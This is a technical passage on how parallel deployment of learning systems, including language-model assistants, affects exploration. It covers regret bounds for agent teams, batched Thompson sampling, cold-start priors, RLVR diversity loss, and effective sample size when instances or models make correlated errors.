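Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, prove how quickly a randomizing team improves with size. In their method, each agent adds its own random noise to the rewards in the shared data and then acts on the values it calculates from the result. The noise is smaller where the team has more observations. If N agents make K attempts each, then, leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the task,

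Total regret ≤ constant × √(KN), so regret per agent ≤ constant × √(K/N).

The team makes KN attempts altogether. A good single learner's regret grows as the square root of its number of attempts, so a team that shares perfectly should do about as well as one learner with KN attempts. Dividing the team's regret by N gives the regret per agent, which falls as 1/√N. With a hundred times as many agents, each agent loses a tenth as much, but the team loses ten times as much. In Wager and Xu's payment experiments, individual cost also fell while total cost rose.

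The proof assumes that all agents face the same environment, receive the same rewards for the same actions and pursue the same goal. It also allows the learner to save effort by treating similar situations as one. If those situations differ in value, the bound includes an extra loss per agent that does not shrink as N grows. An assistant that treats two kinds of codebase as one would keep making the resulting mistakes no matter how many programmers used it.

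Chen and colleagues checked the rate in simulations with 1 to 50 agents, taking the worst result from 500 random environments at each team size. Regret per agent followed the 1/√N curve. Applying that curve to millions of instances relies on the theorem and its assumptions, since the simulations stop at 50.

The simulated version also kept only the data from the previous attempt, because storing the whole history becomes impractical for a large team. This raises the regret bound by a factor of √K, so average regret per attempt is guaranteed to improve only with more agents and no longer with more time. An operator who discards old data after each update gives up a similar benefit.

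### When one shared policy is enough

Agents can reach the 1/√N rate without randomizing. In *Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Agarwal, Ganguly and Aggarwal give every agent the same optimistic policy, which each agent applies in its own copy of the environment. The agents pool their data and receive a new policy whenever one agent's visits to some combination of situation and action reach 1/N of the team's previous total for that combination. Regret per agent falls as 1/√N, but the bound on the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of agents, which is impractical for a product that can release only a dozen or so updates a day.

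Cisneros-Velarde, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *One Policy is Enough*, challenge the diversity requirement directly. They study *reward-free* exploration, in which agents first gather data without knowing what they will later have to achieve. A planner then uses the data to find a good policy for whatever reward someone specifies. In each of K rounds, all N agents follow one policy that seeks out the situations where data are thinnest. The final policy falls short of the best one by at most

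a/√(KN) + b log(KN)/K,

roughly, where a and b depend on the size and length of the task. The first term is what one agent would achieve with KN attempts. The second is the price of acting in parallel. As long as N is no larger than about K, the second term is minor, and giving agents different policies could not improve the way the result depends on K and N, apart from logarithmic factors.

This seems to contradict the ten-corridor experiment because the two set-ups allow different amounts of time. If all the agents enter the same corridor in each round and move to a new one in the next, they can cover all ten in ten rounds. Agents with different seeds could cover all ten in one round. The extra nine rounds hardly matter to a team that has thousands, but Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's agents had only one attempt each. Identical behaviour therefore mainly increases the number of rounds needed,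 and adding agents does not reduce that number.

Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues note that real training runs often have far more rounds than agents. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, used 700,000 batches of games from 5,000 processors. In a live product, the agents far outnumber the rounds. Tab receives between 25 and 33 million requests in each release cycle, while even sixteen releases a day make fewer than 6,000 a year. In that range the second term can dominate, and adding users does not reduce it. The formula then no longer guarantees that diversity is unnecessary, although it is only an upper limit and so does not prove that a shared policy would explore badly.

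A shared policy also works better when chance in the environment separates the agents. In the corridor problem, the same choice always leads to the same place, so identical agents stay together. If an action can have several outcomes, agents that follow one policy soon reach different situations and collect different data. Programmers add similar variety by bringing different code to the same assistant.

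Some evidence suggests that this variety helps. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li (2011) simulated clicks on real advertisements in real web contexts. A greedy policy that never explored on purpose had a regret of 5.0% in click-through rate, compared with 3.7% for the best version of Thompson sampling and 32% for random choice. When the greedy policy chose at random in 0.5% to 2% of cases, its regret stayed between 4.98% and 5.22%. Chapelle and Li suggest that changes in context already made the greedy policy explore somewhat.

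However, varied situations do not help the system learn about an answer that the policy never gives. The shared policies in both theoretical results avoid this problem because they favour uncertain actions. Neither theorem applies to a checkpoint that always gives its best-known answer, even though it is also a single shared policy.

### Acting before any outcomes return

Adapting requires getting data back in time to use them. When millions of instances act between updates, they all rely on the same old data, as if one instance had to make millions of choices before seeing any result.

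Chapelle and Li measured how much such delays hurt performance in a simulation of news recommendation. The system chose among ten articles a million times, with a new article replacing an old one about once every 1,000 choices. Feedback arrived in batches, and the table shows total regret for different batch sizes.

| Choices between updates | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,105 | 24,145 |
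| 10 | 9,049 | 25,662 |
| 100 | 11,550 | 37,141 |
| 316 | 21,594 | 77,687 |
| 1,000 | 59,256 | 226,220 |

Updating only after every ten choices increased regret by almost nothing. With updates after every 1,000 choices, regret was 6.5 times as high as without delay for Thompson sampling and 9.4 times as high for UCB. A batch of 1,000 choices typically lasted as long as the interval between new articles, so the available articles had often changed since the system's last update. Delay hurts most when it is long relative to how quickly the options change. It hurts UCB more because UCB keeps showing the article it prefers until the next update, even if that article is bad, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices according to how plausible it is that each article is the best.

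Chapelle and Li found a similar pattern in records from Yahoo's front page. They replayed 34 million visits in which people had seen a randomly chosen article, and delayed feedback by 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with short delays but got worse as they lengthened. With an hour's delay, Thompson sampling got significantly more clicks than the alternatives.

A system can also update rarely without losing much if it updates at the right moments. Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021), in *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, let the system keep choosing from old beliefs until the number of times it has chosen some option doubles. It then updates its beliefs on all the outcomes since the last update and starts another batch. Doubling the data for an option shrinks its standard error by only about 30%, so the system loses little by waiting. The number of updates grows with the number of options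 times the logarithm of the number of choices. With two answers and 400 million requests, neither count can double more than about 29 times, so fewer than 60 updates are enough. Karbasi and colleagues prove that regret grows at the same rate as with an update after every choice, and in their simulations the two versions had practically the same regret.

For two options, *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that about log T updates keep regret proportional to log T, where T is the number of choices. With about log log T updates, the paper guarantees only that regret grows no faster than roughly √T.

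These results favour parallel deployment, but they depend on small early batches. The doubling rule updates after one or two trials, then after a few more, and uses large batches only once the system has collected a good deal of data. In the simulations that Karbasi and colleagues ran, equal-sized batches did much worse, even with four times as many updates. A product with a fixed release cycle has equal-sized batches, and the first one comes when the operator has the least data. The operator can avoid this by limiting the untried answer to, say, 1,000 trials before the first update and doubling the limit with each release. After fifteen doublings the limit reaches 33 million trials, which takes about a day at Tab's pace.

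### Setting the chance that a new option gets shown

Another way to protect the first batch is to adjust the starting belief. The flat belief described earlier gave an untried answer 40% of requests until the first update. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, let the operator choose the share ε of draws that the new option should win against the current best one, then use a formula to calculate the starting belief that produces that share.

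Let p be the success rate of the best option so far and n the number of times the system has shown it. The new option starts as if it had already had nr showings with a success rate of q, where r is a small fraction that the operator chooses. For comparability, the calculation adds the same imaginary showings to the best option's record. The method then looks for the q that makes

P(draw for the new option > draw for the best option) = ε.

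If bell curves approximate both beliefs, this becomes

(p − q)/(1 + r) = |z| × √[ q(1 − q)/(nr) + m(1 − m)/(n(1 + r)) ].

Here m is (p + rq)/(1 + r), the best option's adjusted average, and z is the point with a share ε of the standard normal distribution below it, about −1.88 when ε is 3%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in q, and for any ε below one half the method takes the smaller solution.

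Suppose programmers have accepted the familiar answer 600 times in 1,000 and the operator sets r at 0.1. For an ε of 3%, q is about 0.49, so the untried answer starts with a belief of roughly Beta(49, 51). For 10%, it starts with about Beta(53, 47). If programmers then accept 70 of its first 100 showings, the belief set for 3% becomes Beta(119, 81) and the new answer wins about half the draws, so the system starts cautiously but shifts quickly toward the new answer when the evidence is good.

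In 800 computer-generated cases, the actual share differed from the target by less than one percentage point on average. That is accurate enough for a target of 10% but imprecise for a target of 1%. The formula also compares only one new option with one incumbent, so if ten new options are introduced together, their combined share can be far above ε.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method for 20 days on Roblox, a gaming platform whose developers upload thumbnail images to advertise their games. Feedback took three to seven hours to reach the system. They assigned each game, with all its thumbnails, to one of three groups. In the control group, whenever a developer added a thumbnail, the system discarded all its records and restarted every thumbnail from a flat belief. The other two groups kept their records and used the new starting belief.

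| | Control | ε = 3% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in displays leading to a sufficiently long play session | – | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| Displays that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner | 64.1% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| New thumbnails that became the winner | – | 71.65% | 71.73% |

Both increases in play were statistically significant. But the control group also threw away its history, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the new starting belief and how much from keeping the old data.

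The comparison between 3% and 10% does not have this problem, and it supports the case for cautious exploration. New thumbnails won equally often at both rates, so the lower rate did not cause the system to miss good options, though the system took longer to settle on them at 3%. Roblox launched the 10% version because it converged faster and because developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt that the system was neglecting their new images.

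The live test is also more informative about discovery than the accompanying simulation, in which the new method earned 9.5% more reward than using a flat belief. The simulation's only new option was deliberately weak, so a method could do well just by showing it less. In the live test on Roblox, more than seven in ten new thumbnails were the best.

### Choosing the most informative comparison

The starting belief controls how often a system tries something new. A system can also learn more from each trial by choosing what to ask. Asghari and colleagues trained language models this way with a tenth of the usual feedback.

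Their reward model, which predicts which response a person will prefer, has 100 small add-on networks that start from different random weights. Each network estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response in a pair to the other, and the pair on which the estimates vary most becomes the next question. For a prompt asking whether a sentence was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment," since a choice between them teaches the model almost nothing about the task. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

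Like the seeds in seed sampling, each network represents a different plausible interpretation of the same data. But here the system uses the networks' disagreement to choose the experiment directly, instead of waiting for instances with different seeds to try different things.

Better questions account for only part of the tenfold gain. The method also updated both models after every 64 prompts, whereas the conventional one collected all its data from the original model before training. Frequent updating beat the conventional method even when pairs were chosen at random. Using 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 310 updates, or roughly three weeks at Tab's rate of release. A live product therefore could not easily reproduce this part of the gain by adding users.

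In this experiment, a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices instead of people. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the conventional one, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated that figure from curves fitted to experiments with 200,000 training prompts, and they extended the conventional method's curve to about 5,000 times that amount of data.

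The simulator also applied one fixed set of preferences to every pair. Real users disagree, and a system that looks for uncertain comparisons could use many of its questions on matters of taste that feedback cannot settle. Informative comparisons can also be worse for users than random ones, because when two responses contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, and in a live product a user will receive it.

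## Checking whether small deviations can discover new strategies

The calculations so far cover alternatives that a system can try in a single step, such as a different suggestion or a longer delay. Some better strategies work only if the system takes several unusual steps in a row. To fix a stubborn bug, a coding agent might have to write a test that reproduces it, undo an earlier change and then restructure a different file. Any one of these steps alone may achieve nothing or make matters worse. Trying single steps then provides little evidence about the complete strategy, and the number of trials needed to find it by chance grows exponentially with the number of steps.

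### How many unusual steps a billion trials can reach

Suppose an agent departs from its preferred action with probability ε at each step and then picks at random among A alternatives. It takes any particular alternative with probability ε/A, so it takes a particular sequence of H unusual steps with probability (ε/A)^H. In N tasks, this sequence occurs N(ε/A)^H times on average. Setting that number to one and solving for H gives the depth that the trials can be expected to reach:

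H ≈ ln N / ln(A/ε).

With an exploration rate (ε) of 1% and ten alternatives (A) per step, A/ε is 1,000. A billion is 1,000³, so a billion tasks give a depth of three steps, and each additional step requires 1,000 times as many tasks.

| Unusual steps in a row | Tasks per expected occurrence | Time at 400 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | under a second |
| 2 | 1 million | 4 minutes |
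| 3 | 1 billion | 2.5 days |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 7 years |
| 5 | 1 quadrillion | 7,000 years |

These figures are too optimistic, because one occurrence is enough only if success is unmistakable. The operator needs about 183,000 occurrences to detect a gain of 0.3 percentage points in acceptance. A billion tasks contain a million occurrences of each single unusual step but only a thousand of each pair, so the operator can detect gains of that size only for strategies that require one unusual step.

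Changing the other numbers doesn't help much. An exploration rate of 10% raises the depth from three to four or five, and an agent that acted entirely at random would reach nine. Having a thousand different sequences that worked equally well would add one step. But the formula assumes that nothing improves until the sequence is complete.

### Committing to a whole plan

An agent can avoid this exponential growth by choosing a plan at random and committing to it, instead of randomizing each step. Teams of parallel agents also need this kind of commitment. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a boat on a grid of M rows and M columns. The boat starts in the top left corner, and each move takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold a treasure, with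 a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The boat reaches the chest only if it goes right every time, which reduces its total reward by 0.01. At first the agent doesn't know which of its two actions moves the boat right in each cell.

In a grid of M rows, a boat that moves at random reaches the chest once in 2^M voyages, or once in about 1.1 quadrillion for 50 rows. A purely greedy agent never finds out what the chest contains. Adding random moves to a greedy policy doesn't solve the problem, because the small penalty for each move to the right steers the agent away from the chest.

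Osband and colleagues use the noise-based method that Chen, Bai and colleagues later applied to teams. The agent adds fresh noise before every voyage and follows the resulting values until the voyage ends. On about half the voyages, the chest counts as treasure under those values, so the agent goes right wherever it has learned how. On average, it learns the best policy within 2M voyages, where M is the number of rows, or 100 for the 50-row grid.

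Commitment makes each experiment less cautious. Suppose the exploration rate stays at 1% but applies to whole ten-step tasks, so that one task in 100 follows a random unusual plan from start to finish. The depth becomes ln(εN)/ln A, which is seven steps for a billion tasks, and a thousandfold more traffic adds three steps instead of one. The share of unusual steps is still 1%, but one user in 100 now gets ten in a row, whereas with independent deviations about one user in ten gets an unusual step, usually just one.

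In the grid example, the first boat to reach the chest has a 50% chance of finding a bomb and losing 1.01. An agent that deviated step by step would almost certainly never get that far. An operator who allows each user at most one unusual step avoids such losses, but also excludes every longer sequence of unusual steps.

### Language models and unlikely answers

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally draws each one from a probability distribution, so its answers vary even if nobody sets an exploration rate. The probability q that the model gives to each necessary decision replaces ε/A, so N attempts reach a depth of about ln N / ln(1/q). A billion attempts reach a depth of about 30 decisions if q is ½, four or five if q is 1%, and one if q is one in a million. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing, setting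 their probability to zero.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this built-in variety can be inadequate even for a single decision. In the training it studies, a model draws two answers each round, a person or another model picks the better one, and the first model updates. A parameter β sets the penalty for moving away from the initial model. The paper constructs an example with only two possible answers in which the model may stay well short of the best policy for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds. When β is small, even a very unlikely answer can be worth adopting, but the model hardly ever draws it.

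For a β of 0.01, the formula gives about 134,000 rounds. If only the total number of draws matters, a service with 400 million requests a day could make that many draws in half a minute, so parallel deployment would solve the problem. Halving β raises the number to 36 billion, or three months of traffic.

Xie and colleagues add a bonus that encourages the model to try responses it was initially unlikely to give. They prove that their method finds a near-optimal policy even if the initial model rarely produces good answers. In a small experiment, it performed as well as less exploratory methods while using significantly less feedback.

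Such a bonus has to direct the model toward useful comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that a related method can keep comparing two bad answers for an exponentially long time and almost never draw the good one. The paper also constructs a case in which comparing new answers with those of the initial model is inefficient. Its alternative compares answers from successive versions of the model. This avoids the exponential delay, but the proof covers only a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers.

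### Whether training finds solutions beyond the base model

Experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) test whether a model can discover solutions through its own attempts. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers measure the results with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows roughly what share of the problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

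*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results from one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

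| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy, but the trained model could solve about 43 fewer problems when given many attempts. With many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23, including all 19 that a different trained version solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain how many problems the base models solved. Manual checks found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers to the hardest problems, and the results were similar in programming, where guessing a correct answer is nearly impossible.

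When Yue and colleagues raised the number of parallel attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, the range of problems the trained model could solve grew slightly, but the base model still overtook it. They suggest that the base model's habits steer attempts toward sensible answers, which makes exploration feasible but also confines it.

Training may have discovered something even if pass@256 drops, because the score shows only the net change in what the model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

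Their explanation starts from the formula for a problem that the model solves with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one of eight training attempts succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on a few favoured solutions. The last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

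When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems left unsolved after eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version matched or beat the base model on all four benchmarks, but three of the differences were at most 0.4 percentage points, and the fourth, a ten-point gain, came from solving three more problems out of 30. So the method mostly prevented losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes most of its method's advantage to continuing to solve problems that the base model could solve.

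Whether a model can learn from failures depends on the training algorithm. The one Chen, Zheng and colleagues used penalises every wrong answer, which shifts probability toward answers the model hasn't tried. A popular alternative, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If all attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this by supplying some of the missing successes. They use 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model can solve, train it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then apply GRPO. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The gain shows how much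 a few first successes can help, but here they came from a teacher rather than the model's own exploration.

These results all come from fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters in the experiments by Yue and colleagues and 8 billion in the replies. Also, 256 attempts are too few to reveal a strategy that a model uses once in a million tries, though it might appear hundreds of times a day in a busy service. Those appearances would be spread over different users' problems, usually with one attempt at each, so the service could collect evidence about a strategy that works for many tasks, but not about an unusual solution to one particular task.

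### How training reduces variety

The narrowing matters for a system that learns from its users because each release must supply the variety for the next round of trials. Researchers often measure this variety by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it always picks the same one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models without any measure to preserve entropy. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had achieved 76% of their eventual improvement. The relationship between performance R and entropy E followed

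R = −a·exp(E) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. In these runs the models were in effect exchanging variety for accuracy, and they spent most of it early.

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely. Rewarding a rare token raises it, but the model seldom samples one. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict updates on the tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high reward. According to verl's *Recipe*, the method's documentation in an open-source training library, this improved average results over GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

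But more randomness is not always better. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), performance suffered when entropy collapsed or grew too large, since very random attempts rarely earn a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training problems, describes a run in which entropy stayed high but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It also found that restricting updates slowed the loss of variety but did not prevent every collapse. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved a smaller range of problems. So a model can vary its wording a lot while using the same few strategies.

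Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, located the loss more precisely using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every valid solution. Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model and drew 320 answers per puzzle at each stage.

| Training steps | pass@1 | Share of all valid solutions found |
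|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The widening was partly because the base model rarely answered in a valid format. The narrowing happened mostly at the first move. The fully trained model could still carry out many solutions from rarely used openings, but it seldom started them. It completed these solutions only 1.8% of the time on its own, compared with 21.2% when Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation.

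A live system that lost variety in this way would explore less with each release, even if traffic stayed the same. If training reduced the probability of an unusual opening from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the operator would need a hundred times as many requests to see it equally often. Zhou and Li partly reversed the loss by blending some layers of the trained model with those of an earlier checkpoint, which increased the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy. Prompting the model for other methods didn't work.

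### What can shorten the search

The depth calculation assumes an agent that deviates blindly, but a capable model doesn't. If the model can complete a strategy after starting it, an unusual opening may be the only deviation needed, and H falls from many steps to one. With an exploration rate of 1% and ten alternative openings, a billion tasks would include a million trials of each opening. If the model completed the strategy in 21% of those trials, as in the Countdown experiment, the operator would have over 200,000 complete examples. This is the strongest case for parallel deployment, but it depends on skills the model already has. The users in those trials also receive an entire unusual course of action.

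Rewards for partial progress also help by letting the system learn one step at a time. If each of ten unusual steps improves acceptance by 0.3 points on its own, and the system tries each step in one of every 1,000 tasks, testing them one after another takes 1.8 billion tasks. At 400 million tasks a day, that is less than five days, plus the time for at least ten releases. Without these rewards, the system would have to try all ten steps in the same task by chance, which would take 10^30 tasks.

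The nearest experimental evidence comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. A model that gets each operation right 30% of the time completes five in a row with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. At 70%, the probability is 17%. After training, the models could reliably solve 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. Some models got worse at operations they had mastered.

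Every operation in that experiment had a checkable answer and contributed to the final result. Many real strategies make results worse before improving them, as when a programmer breaks working code to restructure it. In the grid example, each move toward the treasure incurs a penalty, so rewarding immediate progress would steer the boat away.

The operator can also make the bold attempts offline, away from users. Osband and colleagues note that one Go-playing system trained on hundreds of billions to trillions of simulated games. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does something similar in mathematics and programming, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. Once a model has found a promising strategy offline, the operator can treat it as a single untried answer and test it live on 183,000 tasks at whatever exploration rate seems safe. Finding strategies offline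 requires a simulator or checker that captures what users care about. A test suite can show that restructured code runs, but not whether the programmer wanted it restructured. Where a suitable simulator or checker exists, discovery depends on how much computing the operator uses offline, and user traffic only determines how quickly the live test finishes.

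## Adjusting for instances that share a model, an update or a market

The sample sizes so far assume that every trial brings new information. But instances that run the same checkpoint on the same day in the same market produce partly redundant information, because they share the model's tendencies, the day's events and sometimes customers. An operator therefore has to work out how many independent trials the correlated ones are equivalent to.

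### How correlation limits the sample

Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two outcomes rise and fall together. It is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 for outcomes that move in perfect step. If N outcomes each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, then

Variance of the average = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Independent outcomes would give σ²/N. The extra factor shows how much the correlation inflates the variance, and dividing N by it gives the effective sample size:

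Effective sample size = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit by splitting the variance into (1 − ρ)σ²/N, which shrinks as instances are added, and ρσ², which doesn't.

| Outcomes collected | ρ = 0.00001 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
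| 1,000 | 990 | 500 | 10 |
| 183,000 | about 65,000 | 995 | 10 |
| 1 million | about 91,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 400 million | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.001, a million instances provide about as much information as a thousand independent ones, and so do 400 million. Small shared changes can produce such a correlation. Suppose the familiar answer's acceptance rate averages 30%, but news, holidays and software updates move everyone's rate up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points from day to day. Two outcomes from the same day then have a correlation of 0.001. A million requests from one day would estimate the long-run acceptance rate with a standard error of about 1.45 points, compared with 0.05 points if the requests were independent.

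### What a random comparison protects

A random comparison within one release avoids most of this problem. If a holiday lowers acceptance of both the familiar answer and the untried one by two points, the difference between them stays the same. The test that needed 183,000 exploratory trials to detect a 0.3-point difference still needs about that many.

The comparison does not cancel a shock that affects only one group. If the untried answer relies on a software library that breaks on Tuesday, all of Tuesday's trials of that answer will suffer. Eleven hours of traffic might be enough to measure the difference on that day, but the operator has to run the test over several days to learn how the difference varies.

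Correlation also matters when the operator randomizes by programmer instead of by request, perhaps because users find it annoying when an assistant keeps changing its behaviour. Suppose each programmer makes 100 requests and any two requests from the same programmer have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then about six times as large (1 + 99 × 0.05), so the test needs about 1.1 million exploratory trials. Randomizing by request spreads the trials over many more programmers and avoids most of this increase.

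Estimates of overall performance lack this protection, as do comparisons between days. Suppose an operator releases a new version to everyone and compares its acceptance rate with the previous day's. Each day has its own shocks, so the difference has a standard error of about two points, however heavy the traffic. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 366 days with each version, or two years in all. Randomly assigning the two versions on the same days reduces this to hours or days.

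### When the thing tested is a checkpoint

Instances that run the same checkpoint can give different answers, and those answers are separate trials. But if the operator wants to know whether a checkpoint is better than the last one, each checkpoint counts as only one policy tried. With a million users, the operator can measure one checkpoint very precisely but won't learn how another would behave.

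This matters most for judging a training method. Two training runs with the same method but different random starting points produce somewhat different models. If the models' acceptance rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an operator needs about 44 models from each of two methods to detect a 0.3-point difference between them. More users per model wouldn't reduce that number.

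At Tab's pace, 88 checkpoints take about a week, but each builds on the one before, so they aren't independent samples of the training method. Larger models have changed much less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, and at that rate 88 would take more than 17 years. An operator can train and test additional checkpoints offline, but that evidence doesn't come from deployment.

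### When users affect one another

Random comparison also assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect another user's outcome. Statisticians call this kind of effect *interference*, and Wager and Xu had to correct suppliers' measured responses to pay because of it. In an example they give from research on college subsidies, a small trial can show that a subsidy persuades people to enrol, but if everyone gets it, the extra graduates may lower the wage advantage of a degree. In one analysis they cite, ignoring this effect put the estimate off by a factor of about ten.

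The usual remedy is to divide users into groups that hardly affect one another and treat everyone in a group the same way. A platform might group users by country, because few links between its customers cross borders. The number of groups then limits the sample size, so the 200 million customers in Wager and Xu's 100 countries give a sample of at most 100.

Suppose the average outcome varies between countries with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the platform gives 50 countries the new treatment and 50 the old one, it can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 points. If all 200 million customers were independent, and the outcome were as noisy as acceptance in the earlier examples, it could detect a difference of about 0.02 points. Doubling the number of customers in each country would hardly lower the 2.8-point threshold.

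How much this shrinks the sample depends on how finely the operator can divide the market. In online advertising, Wager and Xu report, the auction format for one search keyword hardly affects bids on another, so researchers can randomize by keyword and get many more groups. A coding assistant's users mainly affect colleagues who work on the same code, so randomizing by team would leave a large sample. Systems that set prices or allocate a limited supply of work may have few separate groups. If the platform has a good model of its market, it can use Wager and Xu's small payment changes instead.

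### Mistakes that arrive together

Correlation makes estimates of harm less reliable, and it affects them more than it affects randomized comparisons. In an earlier example, rare failures wrecked an average of 40 projects a day across 400 million requests. If the failures are independent, the daily count will nearly always fall between about 25 and 60.

Now suppose the failures come from a flaw that appears in one daily release out of a hundred. The assistant wrecks 4,000 projects on the day of a flawed release and none on other days. The average is still forty a day, but an operator who watched the system for a month would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures, even though the correlation between any two requests is only about 0.00001. Spreading risk across millions of instances therefore makes the total predictable only if the instances fail for separate reasons.

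Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

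Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of these rejections may be correct, because all the firms used the same job description and some applicants were probably unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge is likely to suffer the same mistake at many firms.

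*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective sample size formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

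Models also tend to make the same mistakes on difficult legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Asking one model repeatedly has a more limited benefit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unknown quantities. One model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around its average for that question, so averaging them removes the scatter but not the error in the model's average. Using different models helped little, because their errors had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, answers from 30 models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

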